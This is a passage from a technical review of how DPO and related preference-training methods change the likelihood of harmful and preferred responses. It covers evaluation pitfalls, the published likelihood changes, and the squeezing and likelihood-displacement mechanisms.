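Rules that discard unlikely tokens can have a stronger effect. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with a min-p setting of 0.1, which excludes every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. If a refusing first token had a probability of 95% and a complying one 5%, these settings would give a harmful rate of zero. They note that other safety benchmarks use temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0.

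Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless instructions rather than preference pairs, but they evaluated them in the usual way, by counting the responses that fulfilled unsafe requests, in this case the 440 in SORRY-Bench. A higher temperature raised the average score of the models they built on Llama-3.2-1B and made no clear difference for Mistral-7B. Scores also varied with the random seed used in training. In the most extreme case, five models that differed only in their seeds scored between 0.73 and 0.82. Researchers who compare only one model per condition could easily mistake a gap of that size for an effect of training.

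Chat templates, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply, affect fixed-text scores as well as sampled ones. For example, the same model might assign a harmful answer a log-likelihood of −165 nats as plain text and −180 inside its template. If a study scored the pretrained model on plain text and the trained model with the template, the measured fall would include 15 nats caused by the template rather than by training. The comparison needs the same format for both models, even though the pretrained model may never have been trained on the template.

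### When the judge makes more errors than the model

Sampling also needs a judge to identify harmful responses, and when these are rare, the judge's false alarms can outnumber them. For example, if 10 of 1,000 responses are harmful, a judge that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones would flag 9 harmful responses and about 20 harmless ones.

| True harmful rate | Rate according to the judge |
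|---|---|
| 30% | 28.4% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 0.01% | 2.0% |

If training lowers the true rate of harmful responses from 30% to 0.01%, the rate falls by a factor of 3,000, or 8 nats. Measured by the judge's flags, it falls by a factor of 14, or 2.6 nats, and the measured fall would be almost the same if training lowered the true rate to 0.0001%. Among 10,000 responses at a true rate of 0.01%, the judge flags about 200, of which roughly one is harmful, so someone has to read all 200 to find it.

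Missed harmful responses distort a comparison less. If the judge misses 10% of harmful responses both before and after training, both measured rates are 10% too low and their ratio stays correct. The ratio becomes wrong if training changes the style of harmful responses so that they are harder to spot.

Fraser and colleagues report that the SORRY-Bench judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 with human annotators. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and can't be converted into a false-alarm rate without more information. A judge with that score is adequate for distinguishing a rate of 75% from one of 33%, but the score doesn't show that the judge can reliably measure rates below 1%.

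The result also depends on what the judge counts. SORRY-Bench scores whether a response fulfils the request, and Fraser and colleagues found one response to a hate-speech prompt that the judge marked as fulfilment although its content was essentially harmless. A refusal rate is therefore an imperfect substitute for a harm rate, even if the judge applies its definition without error.

### What three studies measured

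These choices make the best-known likelihood measurements hard to compare directly.

| | Ren and Sutherland | Razin and colleagues (safety experiment) | Mouiche and Bahi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | After SFT | Already safety-trained | After SFT |
| Training pairs | Off-policy, general preferences | Mainly on-policy, unsafe prompts | Off-policy, general preferences |
| Texts scored | Pairs from 500 training examples, rewordings, unrelated text | Preferred responses from the training set | Held-out pairs, rewordings, unrelated text |
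| Log-likelihood | Mean of whole-response totals | Mean change in whole-response totals | Mean change in whole-response totals |
| Sampled behaviour | Model judges compare responses | Refusal rate at temperature 0.7 | Model judges compare responses on 30 prompts |

The log-likelihoods here come either from general preference data or from preferred responses to unsafe prompts. They don't measure how much the likelihood fell for text that someone had confirmed was harmful.

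Results can also vary within one setup. In the original safety experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Razin and colleagues found a mean fall of 48.1 nats for preferred responses, with a standard deviation of 22.1 across three runs. Mouiche and Bahi report that chosen responses fell by 11.90 nats after standard DPO on Pythia-410M in their main results, but by 4.84 in an appendix, where they describe the training budget as the same. They don't explain the difference of about 7 nats, which is a factor of more than 1,000 in probability.

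### The minimum a study should report

A study that claims preference training made harmful responses less likely should give at least:

- where the scored texts came from, whether they were in the training data, how long they are and who checked that they are harmful
- the log-likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses before and after training, separately, as totals and per token, with medians as well as means
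- the exact starting model, and the prompt format used for both models
- the change in harmless control texts of similar length
- the harmful-response rate of both models on the same prompts, with the number of samples, the temperature and any rule for discarding tokens
- the judge's false-alarm rate on the trained model's own responses, or a human check of everything it flagged
- the spread across several training runs.

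## How far do rejected and chosen responses fall in measured training runs?

In published DPO runs, the average log-likelihood of rejected responses fell by 1 to 178 nats. The log-likelihood of chosen responses usually fell too, but by less. The largest drop comes from a small model trained on the same 100 pairs a thousand times. Few of the figures come from safety data.

Ren and Sutherland cite 2024 papers by Pal, Rafailov, Tajwar and their colleagues, all of whom saw the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses drop during DPO. The chosen likelihood rarely drops during SFT. Pal's group also proposed DPO-Positive, a variant meant to stop the chosen response from losing probability.

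### The published changes

All the runs below used standard DPO. The numbers are mean changes in whole-response log-likelihood, in nats, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Study | Model | Training data | Epochs | Chosen | Rejected | Safety data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and Sutherland | Pythia and Qwen1.5, 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters | Anthropic-HH | 3 to 8 | fell (plotted only) | fell faster (plotted only) | partly |
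| Ren and Sutherland | Pythia and Qwen1.5, 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters | UltraFeedback | 8 | fell (plotted only) | fell faster (plotted only) | no |
| Mouiche and Bahi | Pythia-410M | Anthropic-HH | 5 | −11.90 | −26.35 | partly |
| Mouiche and Bahi | Qwen-0.5B | Anthropic-HH | 5 to 6 | plotted only | −30.47 | partly |
| Mouiche and Bahi | Qwen1.5-7B | Anthropic-HH | 5 to 6 | −6.24 | −10.45 | partly |
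| Mouiche and Bahi | LLaMA-7B | Anthropic-HH | 5 to 6 | −0.06 | −0.88 | partly |
| Mouiche and Bahi | Pythia-410M | UltraFeedback | 5 to 6 | −7.33 | – | no |
| Mouiche and Bahi | LLaMA-7B | UltraFeedback | 5 to 6 | +1.13 | – | no |
| *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* | GPT-2 Medium | 100 pairs from Anthropic-HH | 1,000 | −61 | −178 | partly |
| Razin and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Unsafe prompts, mostly the model's own responses | – | −48.1 | – | yes |
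| Razin and colleagues | Gemma-2B-IT | Unsafe prompts, other models' responses | – | +54.6 | – | yes |

Anthropic-HH is another name for HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback is a general instruction dataset with preferences based on GPT-4's ratings. Mouiche and Bahi don't name the dataset behind their rejected-response figures for the four models, but the Pythia value matches their Anthropic-HH run, so the table lists all four under that dataset.

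"Partly" means that Anthropic-HH mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and the averages don't separate them. Since most rejected responses in that dataset are safe, a fall of 26 nats there is mostly a fall in the likelihood of harmless text. The two safety rows give only the change for chosen responses, so the table doesn't show how far the likelihood of confirmed harmful responses fell.

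Where both numbers are available, the log-likelihood of chosen responses usually fell between a third and 60% as much as that of rejected ones. LLaMA-7B is the exception, and it hardly changed. In Gemma, the chosen response gained 54.6 nats, which shows that its likelihood doesn't have to fall.

### Ren and Sutherland's curves

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 random examples from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. SFT used the prompts and chosen responses, and DPO used the full pairs. To track the changes during training, they selected 500 of these examples and added other responses to each prompt, including ChatGPT rewordings, answers to other questions, a random English sentence and the chosen response with its words shuffled.

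Ren and Sutherland scored all these texts by teacher forcing at regular intervals (for example, after every 100 training examples during SFT) and averaged each type over the 500 prompts. Each curve therefore shows what happened to one fixed set of responses. This design would be hard to apply to on-policy DPO, in which the training responses change from round to round, and they left that case to later work.

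The average log-likelihood of chosen responses rose from −130 to −90 during SFT. During DPO it fell, but the log-likelihood of rejected responses fell faster, so the gap between them kept growing. The paper plots these curves but doesn't give their end values. In the main DPO figure, the axis for the two curves runs from about −120 to −240, so neither fell by much more than 120 nats in eight epochs.

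The plots for individual models show the relative sizes of the changes better. On UltraFeedback, going by the axes, the chosen curves cover a range of about 20 to 60 nats and the rejected curves about 100 to 200. The chosen likelihood first rose and then fell in these runs, so the same run could show a gain for the chosen response if stopped early or a loss if continued.

Almost everything else they tracked also became less likely. The exception was the string built from the model's top token at each position, whose average log-likelihood rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. That gain was larger than the chosen response's gain during SFT. The squeezing effect predicts this rise in the top token's probability.

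### One recipe and four models

Ren and Sutherland mostly plot curves, but Mouiche and Bahi report numbers. Their baseline is plain DPO, starting from an SFT model, with β = 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10^−7 and a batch size of four pairs. In the main run, they trained Pythia-410M for five epochs on 5,001 pairs from Anthropic-HH.

On held-out pairs, the log-probability of the rejected responses fell by 26.35 nats on average, which divides their geometric mean probability by about 280 billion. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 nats, a factor of about 150,000, while that of the most likely output rose by 5.85 nats, a factor of about 350.

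The reported change in "chosen" responses probably covers only the original responses, although an appendix defines it as an average that also includes rewordings. The appendix defines the margin on the original pairs alone, and the reported margin of 14.45 nats is exactly the difference between 26.35 and 11.90. That match would be a coincidence if the chosen figure included rewordings.

The paper also gives two figures for everything outside the pair. Its results table lists −27.55 nats for "others", the average for the unrelated texts. The main text reports that DPO suppressed "the remainder of the distribution" by 24.76 nats but does not define the remainder.

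Both figures must be averages over selected texts, not changes in the total probability of all other responses. That total is close to one before and after training, because any particular pair of long responses has almost no probability, so it can't have shrunk by a factor of 57 billion. The better figure to quote is −27.55, because the paper says which texts it covers.

With nearly the same training recipe, the log-likelihood of rejected responses fell by 30.47 nats in Qwen-0.5B, 10.45 in Qwen1.5-7B and 0.88 in LLaMA-7B. Mouiche and Bahi conclude that model size alone doesn't determine the fall, and the twelvefold difference between the two 7-billion-parameter models supports this conclusion.

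LLaMA-7B's likelihoods fell only slightly, but it had barely begun to separate the held-out pairs. Its margin grew by only 0.82 nats. With β at 0.1, the DPO loss is 0.69 at a margin of zero and 0.65 at 0.82 nats, compared with 0.21 at Pythia's margin of 14.45. The LLaMA-7B run therefore provides little evidence of how far the likelihoods would have fallen if the model had learned the preferences as well as Pythia did.

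The trained models were also poor, and their replies often got stuck in loops, with or without Mouiche and Bahi's modification to DPO. Mouiche and Bahi attribute the looping to the small training budget. When asked to describe the sea from the beach, one DPO model repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times. A fall of 26 nats in such a model is weak evidence of what would happen in a capable assistant.

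### What makes the fall larger or smaller

Ren and Sutherland break one training step down into factors. To a first approximation, the change in a text's log-likelihood is the learning rate times a combination of three things:

- how similarly the network processes the training text and the observed text
- the model's current predictions for the observed text
- the push from the loss, which in DPO depends on β and the margin.

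**Learning rate.** Doubling the learning rate roughly doubles the change per step, but it doesn't double the final fall in likelihood, because the margin grows faster and the gradient shrinks sooner. The runs in the table also differ in model, data and number of epochs, so comparing them can't show how much the learning rate mattered.

A larger β makes the gradient larger at first, but the gradient starts to shrink at a smaller margin. The gradients for β = 0.5 and β = 0.1 are equal at a margin of about 5 nats, and at 20 nats the gradient for β = 0.5 is about 500 times smaller. A large β should therefore produce a smaller fall in likelihood over a long run, but it could produce a larger one over a very short run. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale gradients by their recent size, which would cancel much of the early difference.

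More epochs widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses for as long as training still pushes them apart. Mouiche and Bahi found that over the first 4,500 training examples, the average push on held-out pairs declined by 43.5% on Anthropic-HH and 63.0% on UltraFeedback in Pythia-410M, and by 3.7% and 5.0% in LLaMA-7B.

More than half the initial push thus remained for Pythia on Anthropic-HH, and further training could keep lowering the likelihood of the rejected responses. In the GPT-2 run, the gap had widened by 117 nats after 1,000 epochs on 100 pairs, about eight times as much as in Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia run. However, this was measured on the training pairs, which the model had plenty of opportunity to memorize.

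Even in short runs, the measured fall may depend on whether the scored pairs were used in training or held out. Ren and Sutherland also trained Pythia-410M on about 5,000 Anthropic-HH pairs, for six epochs. Their chosen and rejected curves together span about 60 nats on the plot, whereas Mouiche and Bahi's rejected responses fell by 26 nats. Ren and Sutherland scored training examples, which may explain part of the difference.

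Ren and Sutherland ran DPO after zero, one and ten epochs of SFT, with the same learning rate in both stages. The likelihoods of the tracked responses fell faster during DPO after longer SFT. They attribute this to SFT concentrating probability on fewer tokens, which makes the squeezing effect stronger.

The effect of the SFT data's content is less clear. Ren and Sutherland found that including the rejected responses in SFT slowed the later decline in the likelihood of other texts. When Mouiche and Bahi tried this on Pythia-410M, the log-likelihood of the rejected responses fell slightly less (23.26 nats instead of 26.35), but that of the chosen responses fell slightly more (12.20 instead of 11.90).

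### DPO on safety data

In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a safety dataset with about 27,000 training pairs. Its annotations record which response is more helpful, which is safer and whether each is safe, so researchers can train on different definitions of "rejected" and compare the results.

Before training, the SafeDPO method swaps the two responses in any pair where the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe, and it drops any pair where both are unsafe. An unsafe response can then appear only as the rejected one. In theory, the optimal model gives every unsafe response a probability of zero, which would be an infinite fall in log-likelihood.

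For their main results, Kim and colleagues judged sampled responses rather than scoring fixed harmful texts. The table below converts some of their figures into rates of harmful responses, one set from a cost model (a network trained to score harmfulness) and the other from human annotators. The human evaluation covered 100 test prompts with two responses each.

| Training after SFT | Harmful according to the cost model | Harmful according to people |
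|---|---|---|
| None | 54.75% | 57% |
| DPO, rejected = less helpful | 64% | – |
| DPO, rejected = less safe | 27% | – |
| SafeRLHF, a reinforcement learning method | 8.75% | 6.8% |
| SafeDPO | 4% | 5.7% |

Ordinary DPO on the safety labels halved the rate of harmful responses, a fall of 0.7 nats. SafeDPO reduced the rate by a factor of 14 (2.6 nats) according to the cost model and 10 (2.3 nats) according to the annotators. These figures aren't comparable with the 26 nats in Pythia because they measure harmful answers of any wording.

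Training on the helpfulness labels raised the rate of harmful responses from 55% to 64%. In this dataset the more helpful answer is often the unsafe one, so DPO can lower the likelihood of the rejected responses as intended and still make the model more harmful.

SafeDPO probably lowers the log-likelihood of the unsafe responses it trains on by a large amount, because it adds an offset to the loss for pairs of a safe and an unsafe response. Kim and colleagues set the offset to 10 and β to 0.1 in their main comparison. With those values, the loss gradient is still at half its maximum when the margin between the two responses reaches 100 nats, and it falls to 1% only at 146 nats, compared with 46 nats for plain DPO.

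The loss therefore allows falls of 100 nats or more, but three epochs of training may not have produced them. Kim and colleagues compared a very large offset to unlikelihood training, which keeps lowering the likelihood of rejected text without easing off, and found that an offset of 50 made the model less helpful. Log-likelihood curves for the unsafe responses would show how far their likelihood fell at each setting.

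### RLHF

The best-known early evidence on RLHF is in *Llama 2*. Touvron and colleagues sampled answers to safety prompts before and after safety RLHF and scored them with their safety reward model. After training, scores shifted upwards and fewer answers scored near zero. In a separate experiment, the lowest-scoring answers gradually disappeared as they increased the share of safety data in training.

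These distributions describe new answers from each model, so they don't show how much less likely any given harmful answer became, and they can't be converted into nats. A thinner tail suggests that harmful answers became rarer, but only as far as the reward model can be trusted. Its scores may be less reliable here because the language model had been trained to raise them.

Kim and colleagues found that such scores can be misleading. When they evaluated SafeRLHF with a reward model and a cost model that closely resemble the ones used to train it, it received the top helpfulness score of 10 and a harmlessness score of 11.8, compared with 1.3 and 7.7 for SafeDPO. This advantage disappeared under independent judges. Llama 2's score distributions may overstate the improvement for the same reason.

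In the human evaluation, the harmful rate fell from 57% after SFT to 6.8% after SafeRLHF, a factor of about 8, or 2.1 nats. This measures RLHF's effect more usefully than a shift in reward scores does, but 200 responses per model are too few to measure rare failures.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the analysis of DPO to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards them relative to one another. It examines how the likelihood of the positive responses changes after a single update. It evaluates the models on maths benchmarks, so the results concern correct and incorrect solutions rather than refusals and harmful answers.

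## Why does the preferred response often lose probability too, and where does the probability go?

The DPO loss allows the chosen response to lose probability, but that doesn't explain why it so often does. Researchers have proposed two main mechanisms. In the first, lowering the probability of an unlikely response moves probability to whatever the model already favoured. In the second, the network processes the two responses so similarly that lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers that of the chosen one. These mechanisms lead to different predictions for safety data.

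### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement over a dataset D. It occurs if the training loss has fallen and the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses y_w has fallen too:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{fin}}(y_w \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{init}}(y_w \mid x).$$

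Here π_init is the model before preference training and π_fin is the model after it. The same definition applies to a single pair without the averages. Over a dataset, a few very large drops can satisfy the definition even if most chosen responses became more likely.

Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, for example if "I can't help with that" loses probability to "Sorry, I can't assist with this". It is catastrophic if they are much worse, for example if a refusal loses probability to the harmful instructions the user asked for.

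When a preferred response loses probability, that probability is more likely to go to other good responses if there are many of them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that in maths only a few responses are correct, so probability that leaves one correct solution has few other correct ones to go to. Refusals have many acceptable wordings, so the probability has more good responses to go to, though it could still go to bad ones.

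Other papers use the terms differently. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses "probability displacement" for a stronger tendency, in which the probabilities of both responses fall towards zero, and cites eleven papers in support. Some papers also treat "squeezing effect" as a synonym for displacement. Keeping the terms separate is clearer, because displacement is a fall in the chosen response's probability and squeezing is one possible cause of it.

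*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures accuracy as the share of pairs in which training raised the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. Like the margin, this measure can't detect displacement, because it can reach 100% while every chosen response loses probability.

### The squeezing effect with four outputs

Suppose a model has only four possible outputs, A to D, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. For now, assume that training acts only to lower D's probability.

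The model computes these probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each output's logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. D therefore becomes less likely when its own logit falls or its competitors' logits rise, and gradient descent causes both. The derivative of log p(D) is 1 − p(D) with respect to D's own logit and −p(j) with respect to any other logit j. When p(D) is 0.01, a step of size one against this gradient lowers D's logit by 0.99 and raises each other logit by that output's current probability.

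| Output | Before | Change in logit | Before × e^change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 1.410 | 0.803 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.244 | 0.139 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.098 | 0.056 |
| D (rejected) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The fourth column sums to 1.756, and dividing by that sum gives the new probabilities. D lost 0.008 and A gained 0.103, about 13 times as much. The rest of A's gain came from B and C, which training never targeted. Their logits also rose, but an output gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the logarithm of 1.756, or 0.56, and only A's rose that much.

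The squeeze on B and C arises only because the gradient raises the leader's logit more than theirs. The derivation in *SPS* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, lowers the rejected logit alone, which can't produce the squeeze because it raises the probability of every other output by the same factor. In the example, A, B and C would each gain 0.6%.

Ren and Sutherland prove two guarantees for a push of this kind:

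- The rejected output always loses probability.
- The most likely of the other outputs always gains.

The second follows from the logit changes. The leader's logit rises at least as much as any other, so its odds never fall relative to another output and always rise relative to the rejected one.

How the remaining outputs change depends on the distribution, but Ren and Sutherland describe some trends. If all outputs start equally likely, the lost probability spreads evenly over the others. The more peaked the distribution, the more likely it is that only the most probable output gains. Less likely outputs also tend to lose a larger share of their probability, as in this example, where C lost 38% and B lost 30%. Mouiche and Bahi call this disproportionate loss in already unlikely regions "valley collapse".

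Squeezing is worse for outputs other than the most likely one when the rejected output was already unlikely. If training pushes down B instead of D, A rises to 0.877 and B falls to 0.056. About 82% of A's gain then comes from the rejected output, compared with 8% when D was rejected, and C loses 32% instead of 38%. Ren and Sutherland also say that the most likely output gains more when the rejected output is unlikely, but in these two cases it gains more when the rejected output is likely, because a likely output has more probability to lose. A low starting probability for the rejected output mainly increases the share of A's gain that comes from the other outputs.

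### From one distribution to a whole response

The example leaves out the chosen response, which matters because both responses in a DPO pair follow the same prompt. At the first token, the two pushes therefore act on the same distribution. The push towards the chosen token lowers every other output's logit by that output's probability, and the push away from the rejected token raises it by the same amount. These side effects cancel, so the chosen logit rises by one, the rejected logit falls by one, and the others don't change. If B is the chosen output in the example, its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.41, and A's falls to 0.52.

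So in this simple model, squeezing can't lower the chosen response's probability at a position where the preceding text is identical. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation and argue that squeezing still dominates when the preceding texts are dissimilar. After the first token where two responses differ, each token of the rejected response follows text that the chosen response doesn't contain. Nothing offsets the downward push there, and the most likely continuation gains probability.

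That alone would change only the predictions that follow rejected text. But the network uses the same weights everywhere, so changing its predictions after one text also changes them after others, in a similar but weaker way. This is how the effect reaches the chosen response. Off-policy chosen responses contain many tokens that weren't the model's first choice. These tokens are in the same position as B and C, and they lose probability whenever the spillover from the rejected text outweighs the direct upward push. Ren and Sutherland prove their guarantees only for a single distribution and rely on measured curves for whole responses.

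The best evidence in those curves is that the string built from the model's top token at each position gained likelihood while nearly everything else they tracked lost it. Their extended SFT also tests the mechanism, because including the rejected responses should weaken the squeeze. After extended SFT, the score of the top-token string dropped at the start of DPO and then rose more slowly than in the ordinary run. After four epochs of DPO, this model's answers beat the baseline's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. This fits the idea that squeezing had been moving probability to worse answers, although including more responses in SFT may have helped in other ways.

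Whether squeezing makes the model safer depends on which output is most likely. On a prompt that the model usually refuses, the most likely output is probably a refusal, so squeezing would make the model refuse more. After the first sentence of a harmful answer, the most likely continuation may well be another harmful one.

### Displacement with one prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement requires long responses or large datasets. They used the Persona dataset, in which each prompt asks the model whether it agrees with a statement and the answer is a single token. They fine-tuned each model for one epoch on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The preferred token's probability still fell by at least 0.21, and by 0.96 in one setting.

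| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
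| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

Each figure is the largest fall at any point in training, averaged over ten prompts. Some of the tokens differ only in a capital letter or a leading space, but language models treat them as separate.

The largest drop, Llama's fall from 0.99 to 0.03, was benign because the model still agreed with the statement and only spelled its answer differently. The catastrophic cases were pairs of answers with similar meanings. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes".

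These runs show that the preferred response can lose probability without several of the causes other researchers had proposed, namely limited model capacity, interference between training examples, responses with several tokens and the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues saw similar falls in base models that had skipped SFT, and with IPO in place of DPO. The squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland derive can't explain the results either, because the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same prompt, so the side effects should cancel.

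### How similar tokens drag each other down

The logits aren't independent of one another, because a language model computes them all from the same vector, the hidden embedding h, which condenses the text so far. Each token v in the vocabulary has its own vector u_v, called its unembedding, and its logit is the inner product ⟨u_v, h⟩. The inner product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results, so it is large when they point the same way.

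DPO can widen the gap between two tokens by moving the hidden state h in the direction u_w − u_l, the chosen token's unembedding vector minus the rejected token's. This also changes the logit of every other token z by an amount proportional to ⟨u_z, u_w − u_l⟩. If the chosen and rejected vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and another token's vector may align better with the remaining direction than the chosen token's does, so its logit rises more.

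An invented example with two coordinates shows how probability can shift to "Yes". The first coordinate stands for negation and the second for how natural the word is as a one-word answer. "No" is (1, 1) and "Never" is (1.5, 0), so h moves by their difference, (−0.5, 1).

| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 1) | +0.5 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
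| Never (rejected) | (1.5, 0) | −0.75 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (−1, 1.2) | +1.7 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 1.25 nats, as DPO requires. But "No" differs from "Never" mainly because it is a more natural short answer and less emphatically negative, and "Yes" is even more natural and even less negative.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for a single training pair of one-token responses. The log-probability of the chosen token changes more negatively the larger this sum is:

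$$\langle u_w, u_l \rangle + \sum_{z \neq w,l} \pi(z \mid x)\, \langle u_z,\, u_w - u_l \rangle.$$

The first term measures how similar the two tokens' unembeddings are. The second measures how well the other tokens fit the direction of training, with more weight on those that are already likely. A second theorem shows that tokens that best fit this direction gain the most. The full analysis also lets the unembeddings change during training. This tends to help the chosen token, so similarity makes a fall in its probability more likely but not certain.

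The probability can go to a word of opposite meaning because the direction u_w − u_l can have a large component at right angles to the chosen token's own vector. Razin and colleagues often found such a component in real models. Movement along that component doesn't change the chosen token's logit but can raise the logits of other tokens.

### The CHES score

For responses with many tokens, the change in the chosen response's probability depends on the hidden embeddings as well as the unembeddings. The model computes a hidden embedding at each position from the prompt and the tokens so far. The multi-token theorem of Razin and colleagues compares the embedding at each position in the chosen response with those at every position in both responses. When a chosen and a rejected position have similar embeddings, training against the rejected token usually lowers the probability of the chosen one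 too. Similar embeddings within the chosen response usually raise its probability.

The theorem gives each of these interactions a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's next-token predictions. Razin and colleagues found that most coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they checked, so they set them all to one. The result is the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

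$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h^{w}_{k},\; \sum_{k'} h^{l}_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h^{w}_{k} \Big\|^2.$$

Here h^w_k is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the k-th token of the chosen response, and h^l_k' is the same for the k'-th token of the rejected response. The score is the inner product of the summed chosen embeddings and the summed rejected embeddings, minus the squared length of the chosen sum. A higher score means more similar responses and, according to the theory, more displacement. Computing the score takes one pass over the dataset and no training.

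The CHES score depends heavily on response length because hidden embeddings tend to point in similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive. Tomihari found that hidden embeddings from different texts had an average cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. In the extreme case where all hidden embeddings are the same unit vector, a chosen response of m tokens and a rejected one of n tokens have a CHES score of m(n − m). A 20-token refusal chosen over a 200-token harmful answer would then score 3,600, and the reverse pair would score −36,000.

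This is a problem for safety data, where the refusal is often the shorter response. The raw score would mark many ordinary refusal pairs as likely to cause displacement just because of their lengths. The length-normalized version divides the first term by mn and the second by m², so the score is zero in the extreme case regardless of the lengths.

### Which pairs cause displacement in UltraFeedback

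To test the score on ordinary preference data, Razin and colleagues calculated it for every pair in UltraFeedback. They selected five groups of 512 pairs, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles, and trained a model with DPO on each group separately. They repeated this three times for each model (OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B).

The groups were in exactly the predicted order. As the CHES percentile rose, the change in the chosen responses' log-likelihood went from a gain in the lowest groups to a large drop in the highest. The pattern was similar with IPO and on AlpacaFarm, another general preference dataset.

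Two other measures of similarity did not predict displacement in the same test. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, which Pal and colleagues had linked to displacement. The other was the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. When Razin and colleagues grouped pairs by either measure, the chosen responses gained probability in nearly every group, and the few decreases were small. Two responses can evidently share most of their words without being similar in the way that causes displacement.

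However, neither alternative was the difference in length, so the score may succeed partly because of length, through the mechanism in the 20-token example. Comparing the score with the length difference alone would show how much the hidden embeddings add. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the length-normalized score worked as a filter on refusal data.

The theory also covers interference between training pairs. A chosen response loses more probability if the same text is the rejected response to other prompts, and it can lose more even if the other pairs contain quite different texts. On-policy safety data seem prone to the first problem, because if a model gives the same stock refusal to many prompts, that refusal can be chosen in some pairs and rejected in others.

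### Curvature and the squeeze

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, describe squeezing in terms of the curvature of the loss. They start from the residual, the vector of predicted probabilities minus a target that gives the labelled output a probability of one. Ordinary training shrinks the residual, but it grows under a negative learning rate, which they use to represent the downward push on a rejected response.

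The residual doesn't grow equally fast in every direction. For small steps, its component along a direction with curvature λ changes according to

$$e_{t+1} \approx (1 - \eta \mu \lambda)\, e_t,$$

where η is the learning rate and μ is the squared length of the model's feature vector. If η is negative, the factor is greater than one, and it is largest where the curvature is greatest.

In the four-output example, the curvature is 0.33 along the steepest direction, which mainly shifts probability between A and B. It is 0.013 along the flattest, which shifts probability between the rejected output D and all the others. A unit step multiplies the residual's components in these two directions by roughly 1.33 and 1.01. When training pushes D down, the effect on the balance between A and B therefore grows fastest, which matches the large transfer from B to A in the earlier calculation.

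The proposed remedy is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that computes each gradient after slightly changing the weights, normally to increase the loss. This adds a term in λ², which acts most strongly in the steepest directions. Luo and colleagues show that the change must have the opposite sign for the rejected response, because with the usual sign SAM makes squeezing worse. They apply SAM only to the model's output layer, which adds almost no computation.

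In a toy problem with three classes, they trained a model to predict class 0 and then pushed down the probability of class 1. The probability of class 2 fell too, and only that of class 0 rose. SAM with the reversed sign suppressed this effect, and SAM with the usual sign made it worse. They also tracked log-likelihoods in GPT-2 on a question-answering dataset and in Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries. Compared with ordinary DPO, SAM raised the likelihood of the chosen responses and stopped the most confident responses from gaining likelihood. It also slowed the fall of the rejected responses, which would be a drawback if those responses were harmful.

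The curvature analysis adds detail to the account of squeezing and offers a way to control it, but it isn't an independent explanation. It uses the same simplified setting as Ren and Sutherland, with a fixed feature vector and trainable output weights. SAM's success provides only indirect support, since SAM can improve training for reasons unrelated to squeezing.

### Displacement in reinforcement learning

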